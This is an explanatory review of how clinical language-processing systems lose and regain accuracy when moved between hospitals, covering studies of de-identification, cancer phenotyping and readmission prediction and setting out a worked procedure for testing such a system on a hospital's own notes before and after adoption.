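The most detailed figures on how many labelled notes a hospital needs come from research on software that finds names, dates and other identifiers. Lee, Dobbins and colleagues (2021), in *Transferability of Neural Network Clinical De-identification Systems*, trained a neural network called NeuroNER on three corpora from Partners HealthCare in Boston. They then moved it to the University of Washington (UW) in Seattle, where they had 800 labelled notes for training and 200 for testing, spread over ten note types. The UW notes contain real identifiers, while the Partners corpora contain realistic invented ones.

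| Training notes | F1 on UW notes |
|---|---|
| Partners only | 0.785 |
| UW only | 0.911 |
| Partners, then UW | 0.917 |

With 800 local notes available, the Partners notes added 0.006, a small but statistically significant gain. They were more useful when local labels were scarce. Lee and colleagues estimate that a hospital training a model from scratch would need to label about 300 notes to reach an F1 of 0.90, but only 50 to 150 if it started with a model trained elsewhere.

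That estimate is too optimistic for some types of note. In the next table, the first column of scores is for a model trained only on a 2014 Partners corpus, and the last is for one trained on all three Partners corpora and then on UW notes. The numbers of notes are totals, split equally among the ten types.

| UW note type | F1 with no UW training notes | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.94 | Above 0.95 with 100 notes |
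| Nursing | 0.90 | Above 0.95 with 100 notes |
| Admission | 0.88 | Above 0.95 with 100 notes |
| Radiology | 0.85 | Above 0.95 with 100 notes |
| Progress | 0.83 | Usually above 0.90 with about 200 |
| Discharge | 0.80 | Usually above 0.90 with about 200 |
| Emergency | 0.78 | Usually above 0.90 with about 200 |
| Psychiatry | 0.71 | Usually above 0.90 with about 200 |
| Pain management | 0.67 | Usually above 0.90 with about 200 |
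| Social work | 0.71 | Above 0.80 only with 800 |

Social work notes contain many names of people, places and organisations, and the model needed the full training set to pass even 0.80 on them. A hospital that mainly wanted to de-identify these notes could label more of them and fewer surgical notes, but the researchers did not test this.

Training on outside notes of the same type did not help much either. A model trained on a Partners corpus of only psychiatric intake notes had an F1 of 0.685 on UW psychiatry notes, slightly below the 0.710 of the model trained on the mixed 2014 corpus. Variety in the training notes seems to have mattered at least as much as a matching specialty.

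Training first on the Partners notes produced a small gain overall but a large one for identifiers that are uncommon at UW. For record numbers and similar codes, F1 rose from 0.587 with UW training alone to 0.793 with Partners training first. For the names of doctors and hospitals, F1 fell by about 0.01 or less.

Local training restored the model's accuracy, but even a high F1 did not make it safe to release notes unchecked. The best model had a sensitivity of 0.923, and a UW note contains about 45 identifiers on average, so the model would get three or four wrong in a typical note. Because the scoring required an exact match, some of those would be partly hidden or hidden under the wrong label, but others would remain readable.

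### About 100 documents for breast cancer notes

CancerBERT extracts eight facts about breast cancer, such as tumour size and stage, from clinical notes and pathology reports. The University of Minnesota built it, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested it at the Mayo Clinic in *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms* (2023). Mayo's annotators followed Minnesota's guideline, which rules out differing labelling rules, a common source of apparent accuracy loss. They labelled 161 documents. The researchers used 60% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 30% (about 48 documents) for testing.

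| Model, tested on Mayo documents | F1 |
|---|---|
| CancerBERT from Minnesota, unchanged | 0.864 |
| CancerBERT from Minnesota, fine-tuned at Mayo | 0.925 |
| CancerBERT built at Mayo | 0.932 |

Fine-tuning on roughly 100 documents therefore recovered about 90% of the difference between the imported model and a local one. The local Mayo model had used the same labelled documents, but its developers had first pretrained it on about 5 million unlabelled Mayo documents. This pretraining raised its score by 0.007, a difference that was statistically significant over ten training runs but would rarely matter to a user. The local model found 37.1 items per patient, and the fine-tuned one found 36.6.

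Local labels also mattered more than the type of model. Zhou and colleagues tested an older kind of neural network, which scored 0.785 when moved unchanged and 0.893 after fine-tuning at Mayo, higher than the unchanged CancerBERT.

Although scores improved on average after fine-tuning, CancerBERT's F1 for one item, the tumour's site, fell from 0.709 to 0.601 when the extracted phrase had to match the label exactly. It rose from 0.759 to 0.786 when a partial match was enough. The model was finding the right passages slightly more often but marking their boundaries less accurately. Scores for single items are uncertain because there were only about 48 test documents.

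### A readmission model that local notes did not rescue

Accuracy is harder to restore when a system predicts an event than when it extracts a stated fact. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, studied ClinicLLM, which is built on the same pretrained model as NYUTron. It uses a doctor's admission note to predict whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. The researchers fine-tuned it on notes from four hospitals in one health system and tested it on new patients from the second half of 2021, with an overall AUROC of 0.736. They also trained a separate version for each hospital on that hospital's notes alone.

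| Hospital | Local training notes | AUROC, trained on all four hospitals | AUROC, trained on local notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 |

At Hospital 4, the general version was barely better than guessing, and local training raised its AUROC by only 0.06. Rahman and colleagues report this as an 11.74% improvement, measured relative to the very low starting score. The gain is also uncertain. If Hospital 4's share of the test notes matched its share of the training notes, its test set contained roughly 440 notes and 60 readmissions, which gives each AUROC a margin of error of about 0.08.

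A shortage of local notes can't be the whole explanation. Hospital 3 had only about 1,000 more training notes, yet the model reached 0.699 there without local training. The general version also did much better on a random sample of Hospital 4's notes from the training years, with an AUROC of 0.709. If the model had failed to learn how Hospital 4's doctors write, it should have done poorly on that test too. Something may have changed at the hospital in 2021. The random sample may also have been easier because some of its patients could have had other notes in the training set.

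The researchers enlarged the small hospitals' training sets with similar notes from the other hospitals. For Hospital 4, this gave 107,286 notes. AUROC rose from 0.709 to 0.748 on the random sample but fell from 0.512 to 0.500 on the later patients. A developer who tested only on the random sample would have seen an improvement that did not extend to later patients.

Local training had a clearer effect on the predicted risks. The average gap between predicted and actual risk fell from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3 and from 0.42 to 0.22 at Hospital 4. A smaller gap can make a model more useful even when it ranks patients no better, although 0.22 is still large where 14% of patients return.

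### Unlabelled notes

Labels are expensive, but every hospital has unlabelled notes. A developer can use them to continue a model's pretraining, by hiding random words in the notes and training the model to guess them. Nobody has to say what the notes mean. Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports*, tested this on brain MRI reports from two London hospital groups, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas'. They took eight BERT-type models, pretrained some versions further on local reports, and fine-tuned them all on labelled King's reports to tell normal scans from abnormal ones. These are the average accuracies, each the mean of sensitivity and specificity:

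| Further pretraining | King's (545 test reports) | Guy's and St Thomas' (283 test reports) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 91.8% |
| On King's reports | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| On reports from both | 97.0% | 95.5% |

The extra pretraining recovered most of the accuracy lost at the second hospital, Guy's and St Thomas', but most of that gain came from pretraining on reports from King's. Adding 85,741 reports from Guy's and St Thomas' raised accuracy there by another 0.6 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Pretraining on more brain MRI reports from London seems to have helped much more than using reports from the hospital where the models would be deployed.

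Agarwal and colleagues also compared local reports with a much larger outside collection, the 4.42 million US radiology reports that other developers had used to pretrain a model called RadBERT. They estimated that pretraining the same base model on 5,633 King's reports would match RadBERT on the King's test, and that 12,267 would match it at Guy's and St Thomas'. RadBERT's reports covered every type of scan, so the advantage of the London reports may come from their subject as much as from their origin. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of reports, so the first few thousand reports raised it far more than the last few thousand.

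Pretraining on all 194,467 reports took a median of 33 hours on one graphics processor. Labelling about 3,000 reports took two neuroradiologists six months, with a third settling disagreements. Accuracy levelled off at around 1,400 labelled training reports.

The same method has achieved less elsewhere. In *Identifying Risk Factors Associated With Lower Back Pain* (2023), further pretraining on 57,000 local notes improved accuracy by about 2%, which was not a significant difference. Models that other developers had pretrained on more than 2 million notes did about as well.

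The number of labelled examples may explain part of this disagreement. Jiang and colleagues compared NYUTron with a model pretrained on text that included clinical notes from the University of Florida. When they fine-tuned both on 1,000 labelled New York notes, NYUTron predicted readmission in New York better. With more labelled notes the difference disappeared, so pretraining at another institution was no longer a disadvantage. The London results fit this pattern. With only 547 labelled reports for recognising seven kinds of abnormality, local pretraining raised the general BERT model's accuracy on tumours and other masses from 68.9% to 87.9%.

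Pretraining and task training probably transfer differently because they teach a model different things. In pretraining, the model learns which words tend to occur together, and most medical vocabulary and grammar are the same in New York and Florida. In task training, it learns which wording goes with which label, and that depends on a hospital's templates, patients and annotation guidelines.

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2026) provides some evidence that the two are separate. It covers Lang1, a family of models pretrained on web text and clinical notes. As pretraining went on, the models became better at answering questions about a text, but their clinical predictions stayed close to chance without task training. A hospital can therefore use pretraining done elsewhere more safely than task training done elsewhere. Task training sometimes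 transfers too, as in the Cleveland Clinic's heart surgery study, where all the hospitals used the same definitions.

### Whether new instructions can replace labelled notes

Agarwal and colleagues also had six open LLMs from 2023 and 2024 sort MRI reports, without training them. The instructions contained condensed labelling criteria, steps to follow and six example reports. The best model, Llama 3.0 70B, was 97.1% accurate at King's, the same as the locally pretrained BERT models. At Guy's and St Thomas' it was 94.0% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the BERT models, a difference of about four reports in 283.

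The researchers had fitted those instructions to King's by repeatedly revising them on its reports. The revisions raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Mistral, from 86.4% to 94.9%. All six LLMs then did worse at the second hospital, by 2 to 7 points. Small changes in phrasing also lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 2.3 points, which Agarwal and colleagues considered clinically significant.

The instructions replaced most of the labels used for training, but the researchers still needed 436 labelled reports to compare versions of the instructions and another 828 to test the result at the two hospitals. The BERT models had needed 1,743 more for training, so switching to an LLM would have reduced the labelling for this task by a little over half.

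Newer LLMs need even less local data for tasks where the answer is in the text. In the Taiwanese negation study, GPT-5.3 Chat, given only ten labelled examples and instructions refined on local reports, nearly matched a locally trained model. Where local labels already exist, training on them can still give a small advantage.

Instructions have been a poor substitute for labels in prediction. After fine-tuning, a Lang1 model with 1 billion parameters had an average AUROC of 0.85 on five hospital prediction tasks, outperforming every general model that received only instructions, including one with 671 billion parameters. This is because the note leaves out some of what makes readmission likely at a particular hospital, such as how it discharges patients and what care is available nearby. A model can learn the effect of these factors only from past outcomes. Stronger general models may narrow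 the gap, but people can't write instructions about local patterns they haven't measured.

### The work of adapting a system

Counts of labelled notes leave out much of the work of adapting a system. Carrell, Schoen and colleagues (2017) adapted an existing system for measuring colonoscopy quality to four US settings that differed in location, type of practice, payment arrangements and record system. They succeeded, but it took considerably more time and effort than they had expected. In a 2017 talk, *Adapting clinical NLP methods for multi-site medical products research*, Carrell put the time at more than two years.

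Much of that work came before any language processing. Each site had to assemble two years of reports, de-identify them and arrange data use agreements and ethics reviews. Sites often had to reassemble their reports after something changed. The system also needed the pathology report for each colonoscopy, but the databases did not link the two. About 8% of the pairs had different dates, so the team had to search the pathology reports for words such as "cecum" and "rectum" to find those that concerned the bowel.

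The stored text can also differ from what clinicians see. In a study of opioid misuse, Carrell found a note in which one line ended by describing a patient as dependent on oxygen and steroids, and the next began with "on oxycontin". The database had removed the line break, so the software read the patient as dependent on OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Someone who knows the database could restore the line breaks, which would take less work than labelling more notes.

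Carrell's team brought the notes from all four sites to one place. This made the system easier to tailor, but every site had to de-identify its text. A network of seven US institutions instead sent the software to the notes, using rules for finding narrowed arteries in imaging reports. The notes never left their hospitals, but the developers had to correct errors in text they couldn't see directly. The rules went through three versions, and the last ignored the normal ranges printed in some reports, which the heart ultrasound system had also misread at Weill Cornell.

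### Adapting a system without sharing notes

Laparra, Bethard and Miller (2020), in *Rethinking domain adaptation for machine learning over clinical language*, argue that researchers have mostly studied adaptation under conditions that hospitals can't meet. They help maintain cTAKES, a free program for extracting information from clinical notes. Users often ask them why it missed something, and then how to add the missed example. They have answered that machine learning doesn't work that way, though they think it should.

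Most adaptation methods need the original labelled notes and the new hospital's notes in one place, which privacy rules usually prevent. Laparra and colleagues therefore sorted the methods by whether the developer can share labelled text, numerical features extracted from the text, or only the finished model. They consider the last case the most realistic for clinical work but found very few methods for it. Of more than 60 recent papers on domain adaptation in the main language-processing venues, 15 dealt with clinical text and one mentioned the limits on sharing it.

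The simplest method for that case, used with CancerBERT, is to give the new hospital a trained model, which it fine-tunes on its own labelled notes. If the hospital has no labels, it can retrain the model on the model's own predictions for local notes, but this risks reinforcing the model's mistakes. Laparra and colleagues want developers to state what data they trained a model on and to supply tools for adapting it. They also want research competitions in which entrants receive a trained model but not the notes it was trained on.

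LLMs have since made the cTAKES users' request much easier to meet, because a user can add a missed example to the instructions. That solves the problem within one hospital, but before sharing its improved instructions, the hospital must remove or rewrite any example taken from a real patient.

Several institutions in the COVID-19 project were also concerned that sharing a trained model could leak patient information through its weights, the numbers it learns in training. They could share hand-written rules more freely, because anyone can read a rule and confirm that it contains nothing about a patient.

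## How to test a system on local notes before adoption

Before staff rely on a system, a hospital can measure its accuracy on the hospital's own notes. Most of the work is labelling, which needs people who understand clinical notes and have time to read them. No single publication sets out the whole procedure, so the steps below draw on several proposals and studies. The running example is an invented hospital considering a system that flags notes that record a patient's fall, so that a safety team can investigate each one.

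### The use, the errors and the pass marks

The hospital first writes down who will receive the output, when the system will run, what information it will have by then, what staff will do next and how they will handle errors. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) puts these decisions at the start of any move into clinical use.

In the example, a nurse reads every flagged note the next morning. A false flag wastes about five minutes, while a missed fall may leave a hazard on the ward. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) recommends choosing the main measure based on the consequences of each kind of error. Sensitivity might come first in screening for suicide risk, where a missed patient could be in crisis. In less urgent screening, PPV may matter more, because a high PPV means that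 few of the alerts are false.

Rough numbers make it easier to choose a setting. Suppose the vendor offers two. On 10,000 notes, the strict setting misses 47 falls and raises 120 false flags, while the loose setting misses 30 falls and raises 600 false flags. The loose setting finds 17 more falls but adds 480 false flags, about 28 for each extra fall. It is the better choice only if the team thinks finding one more fall is worth 28 wasted reviews, which would take the nurse about two hours and 20 minutes.

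The team should then set its pass marks, for example a sensitivity of at least 0.85 and a PPV of at least 0.70, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, people can easily talk themselves into accepting whatever score comes out. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (2026) likewise makes meeting success criteria a condition for starting a pilot. The team also has to decide whether only the estimate must reach the mark or the lower end of its margin of error must too, since this can determine whether a system passes a small test.

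### Choosing the notes

The sample should consist of recent notes, since wording, templates and patients change. It should also cover every department and note type the system will process. Tamang and colleagues advise checking the data first with simple counts, such as the number of notes per year and their typical length. A sudden gap in one department's counts could mean the export is leaving notes out.

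Within each department, the hospital picks notes at random. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*, a 2021 study, offers a model for this step. It tested a program for detecting when parents had written messages from a teenager's account. At each of three institutions, the researchers sorted accounts into four groups by number of messages, then drew 200 accounts in proportion to the size of the groups. A hospital can take extra notes from a small department to get a more precise result there, but it must give those notes less weight in the overall score.

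Ten notes that repeat the same copied sentence about a fall provide little more evidence than one note, so a hospital where copying is common may do better to sample patients instead of notes.

The final test should exclude any notes used to adjust the system. Saha and Edgcomb used 100 notes to write their instructions for an LLM and scored the model on 200 others. All their notes were synthetic, so the scores are weak evidence of accuracy on real notes, but tests on real notes need the same separation.

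### Labelling without the system's answers

Two people should label the notes and settle their disagreements without seeing the system's output. In the study of teenagers' accounts, two physicians at each institution labelled the messages without knowing what the program had found.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* how strongly suggestions can influence labels. Their system uses an LLM to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. In a randomised study, 17 research staff labelled some notes on their own and others with the system's suggestions. With suggestions, their agreement on the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22 to 0.85 in one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 in another, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their accuracy in grading severity rose only from 80%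 to 84%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gallifant and colleagues think people probably anchored on the suggestions. Anchoring may be acceptable in routine work, where consistency is useful, but it would be a serious flaw in a test, because labellers who copy the system's mistakes make it look more accurate than it is.

Two people need not label every note. In an earlier phase of the same project, an oncologist and a research assistant both labelled the first 102 notes. They agreed closely on whether a side effect was present (kappa = 0.91), and the assistant labelled the remaining 782 alone. This nearly halves the work. But the assistant's standards could drift later, so a hospital using this method should also double-label a few notes from the end of the sample.

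### How many notes a random sample needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of true cases in the sample, since non-cases tell the hospital nothing about sensitivity. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²

The number of true cases needed is n = 1.96² × S(1 − S) / d², where S is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin on either side, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. For a sensitivity near 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 true cases. If 5% of notes record a fall, the hospital needs about 139 / 0.05 = 2,780 random notes. If two labellers each read every note and spend three minutes on it, the reading takes 278 hours in total.

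Rare findings require far larger samples. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients, so that a random sample of 500 would contain about ten cases. Even if the program found nine of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.60 to nearly 1. *Developing EMR-based algorithms to Identify hospital adverse events* (2022) describes a plan to review 10,000 charts to get ten cases of any event with a prevalence of 0.1%.

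### Checking flagged and unflagged notes separately

A hospital can reduce the reading by running the system first and then sampling separately from the notes it flagged and the notes it did not. The labellers should receive both kinds mixed together, so that they can't tell which is which. Suppose the system processes 10,000 notes and flags 600:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 600 | 9,400 |
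| Notes checked | 200 | 400 |
| Falls found by the labellers | 160 (80%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Estimated falls in the whole group | 480 | 47 |

The PPV is 160/200, or 0.80. To estimate sensitivity, the hospital scales the count from each sample up to the whole group it came from. That gives 480 falls found and 47 missed, so sensitivity is 480 / (480 + 47) = 0.91.

Scaling up is essential because the checked notes alone would overstate sensitivity, at 160 / 162 = 0.99. The sample contains a third of the flagged notes but only about 4% of the unflagged ones. The Florida study of financial insecurity and unstable housing used such a balanced sample, which is why its sensitivity figures are so uncertain. Bhasin and colleagues provide a free online calculator for the correction, which lowers sensitivity from 0.94 to 0.62 in an example they give.

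The correction removes the bias but leaves a wide margin of error, because the estimate depends on how many misses the labellers happen to find. These are the results for different numbers of misses among the 400 unflagged notes, taking the 480 correct flags as exact:

| Missed falls found | Estimated sensitivity | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.85–1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.79–1.00 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.74–0.99 |
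| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64–0.93 |

With two misses, the estimate of 0.91 is above the pass mark of 0.85, but the true figure could be as low as 0.74. One more miss would lower the estimate by four points.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, warned about this instability in medical screening. They cite a study of a cervical disease test that found no missed cases among the women examined and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have reduced that estimate to 70%.

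Sampling flagged and unflagged notes separately saves less work than it seems to. A single random sample of 600 notes would contain about 32 falls and give a range for sensitivity of roughly 0.76 to 0.97, no wider than the range from the separate samples. The advantage of separate samples is a more precise estimate of PPV, because the labellers check 200 flagged notes instead of about 36. To narrow the range for sensitivity to about 0.85 to 0.96, the labellers would have to find about ten missed falls, which at this rate means reading some 2,000 unflagged notes.

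Searching the unflagged notes for related words can turn up misses faster, but it can't find cases that clinicians described in words nobody thought to search for. For this reason, *Identification of hepatic steatosis among persons with and without HIV* (2024) reviewed 400 scan reports containing fatty-liver terms such as "steatosis" and 400 containing none.

### Subgroups and individual errors

A good overall score can hide a department where the system fails, so the hospital also scores each department, note type and major patient group. These scores are much less certain than the overall one. If one department has 30 falls in the sample and the system finds 27, its sensitivity there could be from about 0.74 to 0.97. A hospital that needs a firm answer for each of four departments must find about 139 cases in each. Otherwise it can use subgroup scores to spot large failures, such as a department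 where the system finds only half the falls.

Someone then reads the errors and sorts them by cause, using a classification such as the one the Mayo Clinic researchers developed. Some apparent errors will turn out to be the labellers' mistakes. The hospital should recheck some of the notes on which the system and the labellers agree, as well as those on which they disagree. If it rechecks only the disagreements, the system's score can rise but not fall, because mistakes that both made stay hidden.

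Errors caused by an unfamiliar heading or abbreviation may be easy to fix. The hospital then needs a different set of notes to measure the improvement, because the first set was used to adjust the system.

### The silent run

The hospital then runs the system silently on live notes, keeping the software and settings fixed. This run shows whether notes arrive on time, how many are missing, how long the system takes and how many alerts it produces. For a system intended for one hospital, *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) recommends this step between a test on stored local data and clinical use.

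The number of alerts alone may change the plan. If the example hospital produces 1,000 notes a day and the system flags 6% of them, the nurse will have 60 to read each morning. At five minutes each, that takes five hours, even though only 12 of the flags are false. The hospital might need another nurse or a stricter setting.

Accuracy can also be lower in a silent run than on stored notes. Gallifant and colleagues ran their immunotherapy system silently on 884 new notes over three months in 2025. It detected current side effects with an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.92 on 263 stored notes. Its F1 for past side effects in the silent run was 0.79.

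Those scores aren't directly comparable, because the silent-run figures also cover how certain the clinician was and whether the clinician blamed the drug. But the F1 for identifying whether the clinician blamed the drug also fell, from above 0.90 to 0.77, so some of the decline is probably real. The researchers attribute it to new templates, different documentation habits and a wider range of patients. All the notes came from the health system where they had built the tool, so a silent run can be useful even at the developer's own hospital.

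Hospitals have little guidance on designing a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how researchers conduct these trials. The most important safeguard is to label a sample of the live notes as carefully as the stored ones. Without those labels, a silent trial can show that the software runs but not whether its answers are right.

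### Deciding, and continuing to sample

With both sets of results, the hospital can adopt the system, limit it to the departments where it passed, ask the vendor for changes and test again, or reject it. If the estimate passes but the lower end of the range does not, reading more unflagged notes may narrow the range enough to decide. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends starting with a pilot in which a person approves each action and staff have a tested fallback.

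After adoption, the hospital keeps labelling a small random sample of notes. Suppose reviewers read 50 flagged and 100 unflagged notes each month. If PPV dropped from 0.80 to 0.60, they would find about 20 false flags a month instead of 10, and would probably notice within a month or two. A drop in sensitivity is much harder to detect. If the share of unflagged notes with a missed fall tripled, sensitivity would drop to about 0.77, but the reviewers would still find only one or two misses a month.

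Simple counts can give an earlier warning. If the share of notes the system flags drops from 6% to 4% in the week after a new template arrives, someone should read that week's unflagged notes without waiting for the next sample.

The hospital should also decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the system. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026) recommends suspending a system when its performance leaves preset limits or a required input is unavailable, and keeping a way to return to an earlier version. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found many calls for clear ownership and rules for retiring systems, but few studies of how organisations monitor or retire them in practice.

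### What changes for large language models and scribes

An LLM may answer in free text, which someone has to convert into a yes or no before scoring. Saha and Edgcomb advise requiring a fixed output format and deciding in advance how to count answers that don't follow it. Suppose a sample contains 139 falls, of which the model finds 125, misses eight and gives an unreadable answer for six. Its sensitivity is 125/139, or 0.90, but leaving out the unreadable answers would raise it to 0.94. In daily use, an unreadable answer doesn't alert anyone to a fall, so it should normally count as a miss.

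LLMs can also give different answers for the same note. Saha and Edgcomb recommend setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and recording the exact model version and other settings. The hospital should still run some notes several times to see whether the answers stay the same.

A system can also use repeated runs as part of its normal operation. Gallifant and colleagues ran key steps three times and had another LLM resolve the differences. This raised the F1 on stored notes from 0.78 to 0.92, and the cost from 1.1 to 2.1 US cents per note. If a hospital tested the three-run version but then used the single-run version to save money, its system would be much less accurate than the one it had approved.

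A vendor may replace the model without telling its customers. The contract can require notice of any change, and the hospital can regularly run the system on a fixed set of labelled notes. If the answers suddenly differ, the system has probably changed. If they stay the same while accuracy on new notes falls, the cause is more likely to be in the notes or the data feed. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation after any change to the model, its instructions or its sources of information.

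Summaries and drafts take so long to check that hospitals may want a second LLM to grade them. That grader also needs testing against people's judgements, including on the outputs it passed. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* (2026) describes such a check for a chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. Reviewers had examined only the conversations that an initial triage flagged, so the researchers randomly selected 100 that it had classed as good, and two neurologists reviewed 50 each.

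A sample of 100 can rule out only fairly common errors. If reviewers found no serious errors in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

For an AI scribe, the reference is the recording of the consultation. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (2026), evaluators listened to the full recordings and rated the unedited drafts on a note-quality scale. They came from other specialties, to make them less likely to recognise a colleague's voice. A note-quality scale helps when comparing drafts, but it can give a well-written note a good score despite one dangerous error, so a hospital should count serious errors and omissions separately.

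### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

A vendor's test results are easier to judge when the hospital knows what the test took for granted. Raman and colleagues propose that everyone who publishes a benchmark should fill in a BenchmarkCard, a short form that records these assumptions. A hospital would then go through the card and mark which assumptions hold for its own use. Their example covers the test in which LLMs received complete scenarios in the UK trial with members of the public:

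| Question on the card | The test | Does it hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Experienced doctors | No, patients write their own |
| Do they contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partly, patients may leave things out |
| Does the model get one message or a conversation? | One message | No, people hold a conversation |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the user decides |
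| What does the test measure? | How often the model is right | No, the result also depends on whether users follow the advice |

Raman and colleagues call the first three "task assumptions", which a developer can check by collecting real messages and conversations. The last two are "outcome assumptions", and checking them requires data on what people do after they receive the answer.

Their staged evaluation follows the same division. The hospital compares the card with its planned use, collects a sample of real interactions, and measures how much accuracy falls when the test includes them. If the loss is large, the developer improves the system before the evaluation continues. The hospital then ranks the outcome assumptions by importance, looks for existing evidence for each, and runs a behavioural study or randomised trial to test those that are important and still uncertain.

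This order saves money, because a system that fails on real messages never reaches an expensive trial. Raman and colleagues also argue that checking the task assumptions takes only a few samples, which is true only for large losses of accuracy. A few dozen cases are enough to show that a system misses half the falls, but confirming that its sensitivity has stayed within five points of the vendor's figure takes more.

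The example questions also omit many details that matter for clinical notes, such as which hospital supplied the notes, when clinicians wrote them, which note types are included and which annotation guideline the labellers followed. A hospital could ask the vendor for these too. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether BenchmarkCards improve decisions about adoption.

### Whether local tests should replace external ones

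In *All models are local* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that hospitals should test every system locally, before adoption and regularly afterwards, instead of treating an external test as the standard of proof. They call this recurring local validation. A shorter version of the paper appeared in a medical journal as *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023).

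Youssef and colleagues argue that researchers usually test a system on whatever outside data is available, which may not resemble data from the hospitals that later buy it. A good result then applies only to one population at one time. They also point out that some systems rely on information about how a hospital delivers care, as well as on patients' biology. If a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would ask how that was possible, given how much patients, care and record-keeping differ.

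Their main example is a sepsis model from Epic, a large vendor of record systems. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, based on three health systems. Later studies found 0.60 to 0.64, and Epic then announced that it would fit a new version to each hospital's patients.

Researchers have proposed testing a system on the hospital's past data, running it silently, and then fine-tuning it on the data from that run. They think even a small amount of local data can help, but local training isn't always enough, as with the ClinicLLM readmission model.

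One objection is that the Epic case also shows the value of external tests. Hospitals outside the three that supplied Epic's figures exposed the weakness and warned others by publishing their results. If 50 hospitals each spent 60 hours labelling notes to discover that the same product was poor, they would spend 3,000 hours in total, while good external tests at five of them would have taken 300. Several external tests can also show how much accuracy varies between hospitals, which one hospital's own results can't.

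*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) includes clinical usefulness among the things an external validation should evaluate, although Youssef and colleagues say external tests can't properly assess it. Such a validation still could not measure how staff at another hospital would respond to an alert.

A practical objection to local testing is that many hospitals can't do it. In 2024, Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he didn't know of any US health system capable of the validation AI needs, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that smaller hospitals are more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances. *Gaps in artificial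 intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that rural hospitals often lack the staff, equipment and patient numbers to evaluate AI.

A hospital can't solve a shortage of cases just by spending more. With 40 relevant cases a year, it would need about three and a half years to collect 139, and by then its notes and the product may have changed. If it labelled all 40 cases from one year, an estimated sensitivity of 0.90 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on either side.

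Youssef and colleagues considered whether a hospital without data could rely on a test in a similar population. They recommend a pilot phase even then, because nobody has a validated way to measure such similarity and two hospitals with similar patients may still work very differently. This is a good reason not to skip local testing, but it doesn't make external tests unnecessary. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap* offers a more workable rule: match the evidence to the planned use. A tool built for one hospital mainly needs local and silent tests, while a product for many hospitals also needs external ones. A buyer can use the external results to choose which products to test locally.

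### Shared testing services

Hospitals that can't test alone could share the work. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2023) proposes a US network of laboratories, run as a public-private partnership, that would test health AI and publish reports on its performance over time and in different populations. Nigam Shah also co-wrote the case for recurring local validation, so the two ideas need not conflict. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the proposal also considers local, government or commercial laboratories, or helping developers to test at each site. It suggests starting with a few laboratories that try different approaches.

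A central laboratory could reject weak products and check vendors' claims, but it would be testing on other hospitals' notes. It would miss local problems, such as a hospital printing normal ranges beside its measurements or its social workers' notes never reaching the system. Finding those problems requires testing on each hospital's own notes.

*Hub-and-spoke network diagram for local capacity building*, by Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, describes an arrangement that might help small hospitals run these tests. A coordinating centre connects community hospitals with universities, vendors and more experienced health systems. An expert centre could supply the annotation guideline, draw the sample, train the labellers and calculate the results, while the notes stay at the small hospital. Local staff would still have to label them, or give outside reviewers secure access.

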